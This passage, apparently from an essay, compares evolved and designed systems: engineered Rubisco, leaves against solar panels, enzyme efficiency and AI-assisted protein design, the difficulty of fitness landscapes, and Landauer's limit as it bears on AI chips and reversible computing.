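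McDonald and colleagues made a Rubisco that is faster but no less selective, which is the best evidence against a strict trade-off between speed and selectivity. They used an AI model trained on 12 million predicted protein structures to score every possible single change to the large subunit of tobacco Rubisco, the part that carries out the reaction. The model recommended changes at 49 positions. They then made about 400 variants at those positions, including some the model hadn't recommended, and put them into *E. coli* that produce a poison only Rubisco can remove, so bacteria with better enzymes grew faster.

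In this test, 16% of the variants did well. An earlier search through about 500,000 random variants had found only 46 that did, so the guided search's success rate was about 1,700 times higher. The best variant differed from ordinary tobacco Rubisco by one amino acid. It was 29% faster and, in air, 43% more efficient at capturing carbon dioxide. Its preference for carbon dioxide over oxygen stayed at 80 to 1. The AI model had picked the right position but the wrong amino acid, so the laboratory selection was still essential.

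This result shows that tobacco's enzyme was not at the limit, though there may still be one. On a measure that combines speed with affinity for carbon dioxide in air, ordinary tobacco Rubisco scores 117 and the improved version 168, while other C3 plants range from 86 to 251. Some plants therefore already had more efficient enzymes than the engineered one. Combining the five most successful changes gave a slightly worse result than the best one alone, and enzymes with ten or twenty changes didn't support growth at all.

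The improved enzyme differs from the old one by a single amino acid, so its absence from plants is puzzling. That amino acid occurs at the same position in diatoms, a group of algae, but hardly ever in plants. McDonald and colleagues confirmed that the enzyme can assemble in a chloroplast. They suggest that plants might make less of it, switch it on less readily, or produce more of a molecule that blocks it. Any of these would be the kind of hidden harm that Bostrom and Sandberg warn about. McDonald and colleagues haven't yet grown plants that rely on the enzyme, so their estimate that their improved enzymes could raise photosynthesis by 15 to 25% comes from a model of a leaf.

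Hoffmann, Knave and colleagues found a clear example of how selection can get stuck. In *The fitness landscape of a form II rubisco in a photosynthetic bacterium* (2026), they tested 15,000 variants of a fast bacterial Rubisco in a different bacterium that produces oxygen by photosynthesis. One change made the enzyme worse, and so did a set of three other changes, but all four together made it better than the original. As with the giraffe's nerve, a designer could make all the changes at once, but would have to predict their combined effect. Such predictions are still poor. In the test, 8% of the single changes improved the enzyme, compared with 0.8% of the combinations chosen with a computer's help.

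Those successes don't show that the enzyme was badly adapted to its original environment. Related enzymes mostly come from organisms that live where oxygen is scarce, and Hoffmann and colleagues put this one where it is plentiful. Both of the improved versions they examined in detail reacted less efficiently with oxygen, and one was also faster. Bostrom and Sandberg would call this a changed trade-off.

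### Leaves and solar panels

Solar panels don't use the evolved design at all. Typical panels sold today turn more than 20% of the sunlight that hits them into electricity, though Ridley gives a figure of about 10%. Their efficiency is around twenty times what is often measured in leaves and more than three times the theoretical maximum for C4 plants. The physical limit for a panel with a single light-absorbing material is about 33%, and stacking several materials raises it.

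Evolution had little chance of making a silicon solar panel. Purifying the silicon involves melting it at about 1,400°C, and living cells work in water. Bostrom and Sandberg say evolution probably could not have produced silicon chips even if they would have been useful, and the same reasoning applies to silicon panels.

The comparison favors the panel, however, because a plant also makes food, stores its energy in a form that keeps for months, and builds its own leaves. A fairer test would measure how efficiently each system turns sunlight into food. In November 2026, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis described a system that uses electricity and a copper-gold catalyst to turn waste carbon dioxide into ethanol and acetate, which feed an edible fungus. WashU's *Edible protein made from waste CO2, artificial photosynthesis* (2026) reports that the system's efficiency from sunlight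 to edible biomass is 4.35%, about nine times that of soybeans. It also makes 22 times as much protein per unit of land.

Most of the panel's efficiency advantage is lost in the later steps, and the system's 4.35% is slightly below the theoretical maximum for a C3 plant. It compares so well with soybeans because they reach only about half a percent. That is no doubt partly because much of what a soybean plant builds is stems, leaves and roots. The system also runs on waste carbon dioxide, while a plant has to collect the gas from air that contains only 0.04%. The last step still depends on an evolved organism, and the researchers designed their catalyst to suit this fungus, which grows well on ethanol and acetate but poorly on formate.

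Plants do poorly in these comparisons partly because natural selection never favored efficient light capture for its own sake. Many plants are limited by water, nitrogen or carbon dioxide rather than light. The upper leaves of a crop in full sun absorb more light than the Calvin cycle can use and give off the surplus as heat. This is wasteful for the field as a whole, but it can help the individual plant, because light that passes through its leaves may feed a competitor underneath.

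Bostrom and Sandberg describe the same kind of trap in peacocks. The species would probably be better off if all males had smaller tails, but a male with a smaller tail would fail to attract mates, so the tails stay large. Similarly, a wild plant that let its surplus light through would help its neighbors outgrow it. A farmer who wants the most food from a field could plant a variety with paler upper leaves, since the light they let through would reach plants of the same crop.

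## Enzymes: evolved and designed proteins compared

An enzyme's design is easier to judge than a plant's, because a plant does many things at once and an enzyme usually has one job. Chemists can measure how fast an enzyme works in a test tube. Physics also sets an upper limit on part of its job, so we can see where evolution reached that limit, where it fell far short, and how close designed proteins have come.

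An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction and is unchanged afterwards. The molecule it acts on, the substrate, fits into a pocket called the active site, where a few amino acids make the reaction easier. Moving these amino acids by a few tenths of an ångström, a fraction of an atom's width, can make an enzyme orders of magnitude less efficient, according to *Complete computational design of high-efficiency Kemp elimination enzymes* (Listov, Vos and colleagues, 2025).

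Biochemists describe an enzyme's speed with two numbers. The turnover number, kcat, is how many reactions one enzyme molecule completes per second when it has all the substrate it can handle. KM is the substrate concentration at which the enzyme works at half that speed. Dividing kcat by KM gives the enzyme's efficiency, which determines how fast it works when substrate is scarce. An enzyme with an efficiency of 10^5 per molar per second, in a solution with 10^-5 molar of substrate, completes about one reaction per second.

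### How fast molecules can meet

An enzyme can't process molecules faster than they reach it. Dissolved molecules reach it by diffusion, the random motion caused by collisions with water. The number of molecules that hit a small sphere each second is 4π times the sphere's radius, the molecules' concentration, and their diffusion coefficient, which measures how fast they diffuse. For a typical small molecule and a target one nanometer in radius, this gives about 8 × 10^9 hits per second in a one-molar solution. The active site covers only part of an enzyme's surface, so the rate of useful hits is usually lower.

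Some molecules that arrive also leave again before they react. If kf is the rate at which substrate and enzyme meet, and kr is the rate at which they separate, then

kcat / KM = kf × kcat / (kcat + kr).

The fraction on the right is the share of arrivals that end in a reaction. It can't exceed 1, so the efficiency can't exceed kf. Labourel and Rajon put this diffusion limit at roughly 10^8 to 10^10 per molar per second in *Resource Uptake and the Evolution of Moderately Efficient Enzymes* (2021).

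Several natural enzymes reach that range. A textbook table from Macmillan lists 2.4 × 10^8 for triosephosphate isomerase, which helps break down sugar, and 1.6 × 10^8 for acetylcholinesterase, which clears a signaling chemical from the gaps between nerve and muscle cells. Superoxide dismutase, which removes a damaging form of oxygen, reaches 7 × 10^9, partly because its electric field attracts the charged substrate.

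When nearly every substrate molecule that reaches an enzyme already reacts, no designer can do much better on this measure. A designer could still raise kcat, which matters when substrate is plentiful, or place the enzyme next to the one that makes its substrate, so the molecules have a shorter distance to travel.

### Why most enzymes are slower

Enzymes this efficient are rare. In *The moderately efficient enzyme*, Bar-Even, Noor and colleagues (2011) collected measurements of several thousand enzymes and found that the average one has a kcat of about 10 per second and an efficiency of about 10^5, which is 1,000 to 100,000 times below the diffusion limit. About 60% of the efficiencies lie between 10^3 and 10^6, according to the survey's entry in Harvard's BioNumbers database, *Median kcat/KM number for the entire data set of enzymes*.

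One explanation is that selection rarely favors faster enzymes. Cells make most chemicals in a series of steps, and once an enzyme is fast enough to keep up with the others, making it faster hardly increases the output. In Labourel and Rajon's model of a cell that takes in and processes a nutrient, fitness rose steeply as the enzymes improved and then leveled off. Random mutations more often harm an enzyme than help it, so enzymes in the model ended up near the point where fitness levels off, far from the physical maximum. That point depends on how fast the cell takes in the nutrient, whether the reaction can run backwards and how much of the intermediate product the cell tolerates, which could explain why enzymes differ so much.

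The survey supports this explanation. According to BioNumbers, enzymes in the central pathways that supply energy have a typical kcat of 79 per second, compared with 2.5 per second for enzymes that make more specialized substances. Far more material passes through the central pathways, so speed probably matters more there.

Chemistry also limits speed. BioNumbers' *Median kcat of isomerases & ligases* gives a median kcat of 33.5 per second for isomerases, which rearrange the atoms within a molecule, and 3.7 per second for ligases, which join two molecules. Some reactions are harder than others, and the best possible protein for those may be well below the diffusion limit. A general trade-off between a high kcat and a low KM is a weaker explanation, because the two are almost uncorrelated among natural enzymes. The difference between a test tube and a crowded cell can't explain much either,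 because it typically changes the numbers by no more than a factor of ten.

Cells can also make up for a slow enzyme by producing more of it, as plants do with Rubisco. But in Labourel and Rajon's model, where quantity and efficiency evolved together and making protein carried a realistic penalty, enzymes varied much less than they do in nature.

If weak selection is the main reason, most enzymes could be improved a lot. But a designer who improves one may have succeeded just by aiming for something that selection never favored, rather than by searching better than evolution.

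### Selection with a chosen goal

Directed evolution tests this directly because it keeps evolution's method and changes only the goal. Researchers make many mutated copies of a gene, measure how well each protein does what they want, keep the best, and repeat. *Synthetic biology for the directed evolution of protein biocatalysts* (2014) argues that this works because organisms mostly had no need for faster enzymes.

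Protein design can also produce enzymes for reactions that no organism performs. *De novo design and evolution of an artificial metathase* (2025) describes a designed protein that holds a ruthenium compound and uses it to exchange groups between carbon–carbon double bonds. After several rounds of selection, a version with eight mutations completed at least 12 times as many reactions as the original. It also worked inside living *E. coli*.

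Directed evolution needs a quick test, since researchers have to measure a great many variants. Even then, they can test only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. A protein of 300 amino acids has 5,700 variants with one change, about 16 million with two and about 31 billion with three. If an improvement requires three changes that do nothing separately, directed evolution has little chance of finding it. Researchers can choose the goal, which is an advantage over natural selection, but directed evolution still can't select a change because it will be useful later.

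### Enzymes designed on a computer

When protein engineering began in the 1980s, designing a complete protein was only an aspiration, as Ai, Arnold and colleagues (2026) recount in *Protein engineering*. Early designed enzymes worked poorly. Researchers calculated an ideal active site and then looked for a natural protein that could hold it, but few were suitable and the calculations were inaccurate. *Of Revolutions and Roadblocks* (2025) notes that these enzymes needed extensive directed evolution before they became useful.

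The Kemp elimination, a reaction that removes a hydrogen ion and opens a ring of atoms, became a standard test of enzyme design because no known natural enzyme evolved to perform it. Earlier computer-designed enzymes for it had efficiencies of 1 to 420. Listov and colleagues tried to design more efficient ones without testing large numbers of mutants.

The researchers cut up five related natural proteins, recombined the pieces into thousands of new frames, and calculated changes that would make the frames more stable. They then fitted the frames with an active site based on quantum-mechanical calculations. This gave millions of designs, of which they made 73. Only three were active, and the best had an efficiency of 210. They then redesigned the active sites of the two best and made 18 versions, one of which reached an efficiency of 12,700.

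For almost two decades, every design for this reaction had included an amino acid whose flat ring was thought to help hold the substrate. The researchers also found, in a single laboratory test, that this theory was mistaken. Replacing the amino acid with one that has no ring made the enzyme ten times as efficient, at 123,000, with a kcat of 30 per second.

| Enzyme | Efficiency (per molar per second) |
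|---|---|
| Superoxide dismutase (natural) | 7 × 10^9 |
| Triosephosphate isomerase (natural) | 2.4 × 10^8 |
| Average natural enzyme | about 10^5 |
| Earlier designs for the Kemp elimination | 1 to 420 |
| Listov and colleagues, best of the first 73 | 210 |
| Listov and colleagues, best of the next 18 | 12,700 |
| Listov and colleagues, after one more change | 123,000 |

The final enzyme is therefore about as efficient as an average natural one, and about 2,000 times less efficient than triosephosphate isomerase. The comparison is inexact because the reactions differ in difficulty. The researchers made fewer than 100 proteins to get to this enzyme, not counting those they made to understand the result or to try another approach.

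Catalytic efficiency (kcat/KM) alone can make a designed enzyme look better than it is, because tight substrate binding raises it even when the reaction is slow. Some enzymes built on AI-generated proteins had efficiencies of 10^4 to 10^5 M^-1 s^-1, but only because they bound the substrate very tightly. Their kcat stayed below 1 per second, meaning each enzyme converted less than one substrate molecule per second even at its maximum rate.

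*Computational enzyme design by catalytic motif scaffolding* (2025) combined AI with atomic calculations to design some enzymes that break a bond between carbon atoms and others that form one. Both sets rivaled enzymes optimized by directed evolution. In *Zero-shot design of a de novo metalloenzyme*, El Nesr, Dürr and colleagues (2026) designed a protein that uses two zinc atoms to remove phosphate groups. It sped up the reaction by a factor of up to 3 × 10^13 compared with water alone, which is similar to natural enzymes of this kind. Their program was itself an evolutionary algorithm, which used simulated selection to find designs that scored well on several goals at once.

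### Proteins from a general-purpose AI

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that a general-purpose language model could do part of this work. *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes how GPT-6.2 used reasoning and code to design the shapes of small proteins that attach to a chosen spot on a target. A specialized model then supplied the amino acid sequences for these shapes, and other specialized models helped choose which candidates to make.

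OpenAI's laboratory partner tested 322 proteins, and 35 of them (about 11%) bound their targets. The success rate depended heavily on the target. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports 18 hits for one immune protein but only one for TrkA, the hardest of the five targets. The original study of RFdiffusion, a specialized design model, reported higher success rates, but success rates depend on how strictly researchers filter the candidates and what they count as binding.

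In a separate experiment, GPT-6.2 also wrote sequences itself, given the shapes of proteins already known to bind. For one target, 75 of its 88 sequences worked, and for another, 8 of 59 did.

Binding is easier than catalysis, because an enzyme has to bind its substrate, hold it in exactly the right position, change it and then release the product. Building a protein around a given structural feature is closer to enzyme design, since an active site is such a feature. In a computer test of this task, 43.7% of the designs from an unreleased OpenAI model met the criteria, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion.

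### What designers borrow from evolution

Nearly all of these methods use the results of natural evolution. Listov and colleagues built their frames from natural fragments and used lists of the amino acids that related proteins have at each position. AI models depend on evolved proteins even more, because they learn from natural sequences and structures. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* explains that the company trained an earlier protein model, GPT-4b micro, on sequences together with information about their evolutionary relatives.

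In Listov and colleagues' experiments, evolution provided a frame that folds properly, and the designers added the ability to perform the reaction. The recombined natural frame had no detectable activity by itself. With the 15 changes that formed the new active site, its efficiency was 2,900, even without the changes that made it more stable. Inside the active site, the researchers had also dropped their usual rule of choosing only amino acids found in natural relatives.

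It is harder to tell how much GPT-6.2's designs depend on evolved proteins. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that some scientists suspect language models of partly reproducing their training data. As evidence against simple copying, OpenAI cites two sequences the model wrote for the same unpublished shape. It says they differed at 44 positions and both showed signs of binding. But a model can avoid copying any particular protein and still rely on patterns it learned from evolved ones.

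Designers' use of natural proteins doesn't count against the claim that future designers could make better proteins than evolution has, because they will have those proteins to learn from too. But comparing a few months of design work with billions of years of evolution is unfair if the designers started from evolution's results. The same applies to AI models that learned from human text.

El Nesr and colleagues say their enzyme design method needs neither natural templates nor evolutionary information. Laboratories can also produce new data. Kell and Roberts (2026), in *How far can you go*, estimate that measuring 10^5 to 10^6 variants should be enough for a reasonable first model of how a typical protein's sequence affects its speed. Such a model could point to proteins unlike any in nature. Because researchers have measured only a minuscule sample of the possible sequences, Kell and Roberts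 expect some possible proteins to be much better than any known one, but they also expect better proteins to be rarer.

A word game shows why a model is so valuable. A string of 100 letters scores points for the distance in the alphabet between each letter and the next. If only the letters that stand for amino acids are allowed, the highest possible score is 2,376, which anyone who knows the rule can reach by alternating A and Y. Among 10^15 random mutants of a random string that scores 771, the best is estimated to score not much above 1,533. Repeated selection would do better than a single batch of mutants, and the rules for proteins are much harder to discover, but knowing them gives a similar advantage.

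### When even a local peak is out of reach

Even a better searcher than evolution may face problems that no searcher can solve quickly. *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (Artem Kaznatcheev, 2019) showed that on some fitness landscapes evolution would need an infeasible amount of time to reach even a local peak.

Some of these landscapes have a single peak and a short uphill path to it from every starting point. A population that accepts one helpful mutation at a time still fails to reach the peak, but a designer who can see the path can follow it there.

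Other landscapes are harder because some pairs of changes do harm separately but help together. Kaznatcheev proved that, for landscapes of this kind in general, no evolutionary process can quickly find even a local peak, even if it sometimes goes downhill or makes large jumps. If computer scientists are right that such problems have no efficient general solution, the same limit applies to human engineers and to a superintelligence, even when genes interact only in pairs. A particular landscape may still have a fast solution.

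On some fitness landscapes, a designer who knows how the parts interact can find the best design, while any search that accepts only improvements would take too long. Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, constructed such a landscape from a chain of blocks with eight genes each. From a certain starting point, the number of steps on every uphill path to a peak grows exponentially with the number of blocks. Yet a computer can easily find the highest peak by working along the chain, considering only four genes at a time. At each stage, it compares 16 combinations and records the best way to complete the earlier part of the chain for each one. For 1,000 genes, that takes at most about 16,000 comparisons.

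Nobody knows how common hard landscapes are in nature, which Kaznatcheev calls an open empirical question. Kell and Roberts review attempts to measure how strongly the parts of real molecules interact. In one study, researchers tested how well all 1,048,576 possible ten-letter DNA-like strands bind a protein, and found that each letter's effect depended on fewer than one other letter on average. For several proteins, estimates are between one and three interacting parts, though some proteins have much more rugged landscapes. Landscapes can be hard even when each part interacts with only one other, but a typical landscape of that kind may not be.

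A designer can also change the problem by first making the whole protein more stable, as Listov and colleagues did. This leaves more room for changes that improve its activity but might otherwise make it unfold. Their stabilizing and active-site changes together had a larger effect than their separate effects would suggest. Engineers often divide a machine into modules for a similar reason, to improve one part without disrupting the rest.

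Modules help only if the designer also controls how they connect. *Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents* (2026) shows that linking two easy landscapes through a single extra variable can create exponentially long climbs. In some of these landscapes, every starting point also has a short climb, so the length of the climb depends on how the searcher chooses among the uphill steps.

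A designer often doesn't need to find a peak. Known algorithms can quickly find a design that no single change would improve by more than, say, 1%, even when finding an exact peak is infeasible. Someone who needs a certain chemical can also use more of a mediocre enzyme, choose a different series of reactions, or use a metal catalyst that no cell could make. Designers have less freedom when they can't relax the requirements. An enzyme meant as a drug, for example, has to work at body temperature, survive in the blood and avoid provoking the immune system.

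## Landauer's limit, AI chips and reversible computing

Just as diffusion limits how fast enzymes can work, Landauer's limit, the minimum heat released by erasing a bit, caps how much computation an ordinary computer can do with a joule of energy. We can compare that maximum with what AI chips do now.

### Where the limit comes from

We can model a bit as a particle that sits in one of two valleys. The bit is 0 if the particle is in the left valley and 1 if it is in the right. Erasing the bit means getting the particle into the left valley whichever valley it started in, so two possible states become one. This can't happen in an isolated system, because under the laws of motion different starting states always lead to different final states. If the particle's position no longer shows where it started, the difference must have passed into something else, usually the random motion of nearby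 molecules.

Physicists measure this with entropy, which for W equally likely states is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant. A bit that could be either 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2, and an erased bit has none. The second law of thermodynamics forbids total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, and therefore

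Q ≥ kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this gives the roughly 3 × 10^-21 joules mentioned earlier. The limit is proportional to temperature, so at 3 kelvin it is a hundred times lower.

Rolf Landauer of IBM published the argument in 1961. It applies to most of the logic in a computer as well as to erasure. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could come from three different pairs of inputs, so the gate discards information.

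Landauer's colleague Charles Bennett points out in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2011) that erasing a random bit only moves its entropy into the surroundings, so the process could in principle run backwards. But the bits inside a computer are usually determined by the program's input, so they have no entropy to move, and erasing them creates new entropy. This waste is avoidable because the computer still has the information needed to undo the step.

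### Laboratory tests

For fifty years nobody could test the limit, because the heat from erasing a single bit is too small to measure directly. Physicists then learned to calculate it from a particle's path and the forces on it. *Information and thermodynamics* describes the first test, done in 2012 with a glass bead in water. A laser that switched rapidly between two points a micrometer apart gave the bead two places to rest. The experimenters lowered the barrier between them, pushed the bead to one side by moving the water, and raised the barrier again. As they slowed the process, the average heat fell toward Landauer's limit.

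However, the bead ended up on the correct side at most about 95% of the time, and the limit is lower when erasure sometimes fails. If erasure succeeds with probability p, the limit is kT[ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)], which at p = 0.95 is 71% of the full kT ln 2.

Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, achieved complete erasure. A camera tracked a fluorescent particle, and a computer adjusted the voltages around it every hundredth of a second, pushing it as if it were in a landscape with two valleys. The work needed, extrapolated to infinitely slow erasure, was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT, close to the predicted 0.693 kT. The researchers then repeated the procedure without tilting the landscape, so the particle could end in either valley and they erased nothing. This took only about 0.05 kT, which is strong evidence that the heat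 comes from the erasure itself, not the handling of the particle. Single erasures sometimes took less than the limit because random collisions helped, but the average did not.

The limit has also held in very different systems. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (Hong, 2014) found results consistent with it in tiny magnets, which are closer to real storage devices. *Single-atom demonstration of quantum Landauer principle* (2018) confirmed a quantum version with one trapped ion.

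Getting close to the limit takes time. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, used a tiny vibrating lever as a one-bit memory. When erasure takes about a fifth of a second, the work needed is within 1% of the limit. For slow erasure, the extra work is inversely proportional to the time allowed, and at 9 milliseconds the total is about 60% above the limit. At about 1 millisecond, the simplest method often left the lever in the wrong state. A method produced by a neural network trained by simulated evolution erased the bit reliably in that time with a quarter of the work.

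### From bits to arithmetic

A joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits at room temperature. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, converts this into a limit on arithmetic in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025). It considers an operation that takes two 8-bit numbers and returns one. The operation discards at least eight of the sixteen input bits, and Forethought allows two more erasures for intermediate steps. At ten erasures per operation, the limit is 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Forethought put the chips of March 2025 at about 10^13 FLOP per joule, 6.5 orders of magnitude below the limit.

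Manufacturers' specifications allow the same calculation for newer chips. The figures for Rubin come from NVIDIA, and those for Maia 200 from Microsoft's *Maia 200*. The figures for the other two chips come from heise's *Microsoft Azure*, and their power figures are estimates.

| Chip | 8-bit FLOP/s | Power (watts) | FLOP per joule | Gap to the limit (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Rubin | 1.75 × 10^16 | 1,800 | 9.7 × 10^12 | 6.5 |
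| Microsoft Maia 200 | 5.1 × 10^15 | 750 | 6.8 × 10^12 | 6.6 |
| Google TPU v7 | 4.6 × 10^15 | 1,000 | 4.6 × 10^12 | 6.8 |
| Amazon Trainium 3 | 2.5 × 10^15 | 700 | 3.6 × 10^12 | 6.9 |

The best of these chips matches Forethought's round number, so the gap is still about 6.5 orders of magnitude. ServeTheHome reports that Google's newer training chip, the TPU 8t, delivers about twice the performance per watt of the TPU v7. That would put it near Rubin if the comparison uses the same kind of arithmetic.

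These are peak speeds, and real programs rarely reach them. Cooling, networking and other equipment also use power. NVIDIA expects a 100-megawatt data center with 40,000 Rubin chips to reach 7 × 10^20 8-bit FLOP/s, which is 7 × 10^12 FLOP per joule for the whole site.

Much of the recent progress in energy efficiency has come from using shorter numbers. On 16-bit numbers, Rubin performs about 2.2 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, only 1.6 times as many as NVIDIA's H100, a leading chip of 2023. Rubin reaches 1.9 × 10^13 FLOP per joule on 4-bit numbers, but those operations discard about half as many bits as 8-bit ones, so the gap to Landauer's limit hardly changes.

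### Why chips stop earlier

A chip that used only kT ln 2 of energy per bit would constantly make errors. The chance that random thermal motion carries a bit over an energy barrier of height E is roughly e^(−E/kT). If the barrier is kT ln 2, that chance is one half, so the memory is useless.

An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles per second. If each transistor had one chance to fail per cycle, an energy barrier of 40 kT would allow about 600 errors a second. A barrier of 60 kT, which is 87 times Landauer's limit, would reduce this to about one error every nine days. Reliable switching therefore uses up nearly two of the 6.5 orders of magnitude unless the chip recovers the energy afterwards, and ordinary chips lose almost all of it as heat.

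Moving information takes more energy than processing it. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate that a 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules (1.5 × 10^-13 joules), sending a single bit across the chip about 600, and fetching one from the main memory about 5,000. A wire stores charge in proportion to its length, and the amount per centimeter has hardly changed in 15 years. So sending a bit along a wire of the same length takes as much energy as before, even though smaller transistors need less energy to switch.

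Lower voltage would help with both, because the energy to charge a wire grows with the square of the voltage. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts, and the theoretical minimum for a working transistor is 0.036 volts. But at that minimum, an "on" transistor passes only about four times as much current as an "off" one, so complex circuits would need a lot of error correction. Very low voltages also make circuits slow, which gives current more time to leak through transistors that should be off. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that a practical chip needs 0.2 volts to keep leakage acceptable and another 0.3 volts to drive enough current.

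General-purpose hardware adds overhead too. According to Ho and colleagues, an H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs per cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier needs roughly 4,800. Many of the extra transistors handle different number formats or control the flow of data. Removing them would save energy but limit what the chip could do.

### How much room the present technology has

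Ho and colleagues, who worked at the research group Epoch AI, combined these obstacles into an estimate for CMOS, the technology of nearly all current processors. They added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per meter × wire length × number of wires × voltage²).

Capacitance measures how much charge a wire stores at a given voltage. For each quantity they chose a range that the best possible 4-bit chip might reach:

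| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules |
| Switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometers |
| Capacitance per centimeter | 0.2 to 2 picofarads |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

In the middle of these ranges, switching and wiring each take about 5 × 10^-17 joules per operation, and leakage is small enough to ignore. The researchers repeatedly drew random values from the ranges, which gave a typical maximum of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule.

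To compare this with the H100, they assumed that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The maximum is then 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, about 207 times what the H100 achieves. The typical error in the estimate is a factor of five either way, so the possible improvement could easily be anywhere from 40-fold to 1,000-fold. By the same estimate, efficiency could improve on Rubin's by about 130-fold for 16-bit numbers and 240-fold for 4-bit ones.

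The estimate is optimistic in one respect because it counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic units and omits memory access. But it also excludes alternatives such as light-based connections, analog computing and chips that compute inside their memory. Present technology could therefore probably improve by a little over two of the 6.5 orders of magnitude, and the other four would need a different kind of hardware.

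Energy isn't yet the main expense, either. In 2023 an H100 sold for about $30,000, while running it for five years used about $3,000 of electricity. If chips become much cheaper to make, the cost of electricity will limit how far the price of computation can fall.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to steps that discard information. In 1973, Bennett showed that a computer can avoid such steps through reversible computing, in which it keeps enough information to undo everything it does.

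A simple reversible gate takes two bits, x and y, and replaces y with y + x, where 1 + 1 counts as 0:

| x and y before | x and y after |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

The gate gives a different output for each of the four possible inputs, so no two states merge, and applying it again restores the original bits. If y starts at 0, the gate copies x into it. If y is already a copy of x, the gate resets it to 0. This reset has no minimum heat, because x still holds the information.

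This gate isn't enough to build a whole computer, but a version with three bits is. It flips the third bit only if the first two are both 1, so it does the work of an AND gate while keeping the inputs. Suppose a program has to find out whether three bits a, b and c are all 1, using a scratch bit and a result bit that both start at 0:

1. Flip the scratch bit if a and b are both 1.
2. Flip the result bit if the scratch bit and c are both 1.
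3. Repeat the first step, which returns the scratch bit to 0.

The result bit now holds the answer, and the scratch bit is ready to reuse. An ordinary computer would have needed only two steps, but it would have discarded information. Bennett's general method works the same way on a larger scale. The computer saves its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs the program backwards to clear the rest.

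Experiments support the principle. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes one in which charge moved through a resistor. Moving the charge without erasing information could release far less heat than kT ln 2.

### What reversibility requires

A reversible computer needs memory for its intermediate results and time to run backwards. A programmer can reduce the memory by clearing results early and recomputing them later, which takes more steps. Bennett says a well-designed reversible program need not use much more time or memory than the irreversible original, but it must keep a copy of its input.

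Speed matters more, because in most proposed designs the heat per step is proportional to the speed and disappears only as the speed approaches zero. A machine running at a hundredth of its normal speed would release a hundredth of the heat per step, but it would take a hundred such machines to do the same work in the same time. Reversible computing therefore saves energy by using more hardware, which is a poor trade while a chip costs ten times as much as its electricity.

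Idealized frictionless machines could avoid this trade-off. Bennett's example is a computer made of colliding balls, which would run at constant speed without releasing heat. It would have to be completely isolated from outside disturbance, and quantum mechanics would still limit its speed.

Errors also prevent the heat from falling to zero. Thermal noise sometimes flips a bit, and correcting it means erasing the information about what went wrong. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) point out in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that creating blank memory also requires erasure. But these erasures can be rare. If a machine had to erase one bit per million operations, Landauer's limit would allow it 3 × 10^26 operations per joule at room temperature, ten million times the limit for ordinary 8-bit arithmetic. However, an operation here may be a single gate, and arithmetic takes many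 gates.

### Reversible chips in 2025 and 2026

Michael Frank, who now works at the London start-up Vaire, built reversible test circuits at MIT in the 1990s. In 2025 Vaire tested a chip called Ice River, which has a built-in circuit that recycles energy. According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, the energy swings back and forth like a pendulum instead of turning into heat after each use.

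Kahn (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Vaire expected its technology to halve the electricity that many computations need. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors and 1.41 for a circuit that adds numbers, at 500 million cycles per second. If the factor is the energy used without recovery divided by the energy used with it, the adder saved 29%, which is consistent with the saving of about 30% given in TechRadar's *'More like a pendulum than a hammer'*.

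The comparison doesn't show that Ice River beats a good conventional chip. Hannah Earley, Vaire's chief technology officer, told eeNews Europe that the team had deliberately kept the logic simple and unoptimized, and that a second chip would aim for competitive speed, power and size. Ice River also uses a 22-nanometer manufacturing process, much older than the 3-nanometer process used for Maia 200.

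FirstPrinciples cites theoretical estimates that reversible chips could be up to 4,000 times as efficient as irreversible ones, and reports that Vaire plans a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. Vaire expects all computation to be reversible within 15 years. A 4,000-fold improvement on Rubin would give about 4 × 10^16 FLOP per joule, nearly a thousand times below Landauer's limit for ordinary computing. Reversible computing may therefore be useful long before it passes that limit, because it also recovers the much larger amounts of energy chips now lose in switches and wires.

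### Waiting for a colder universe

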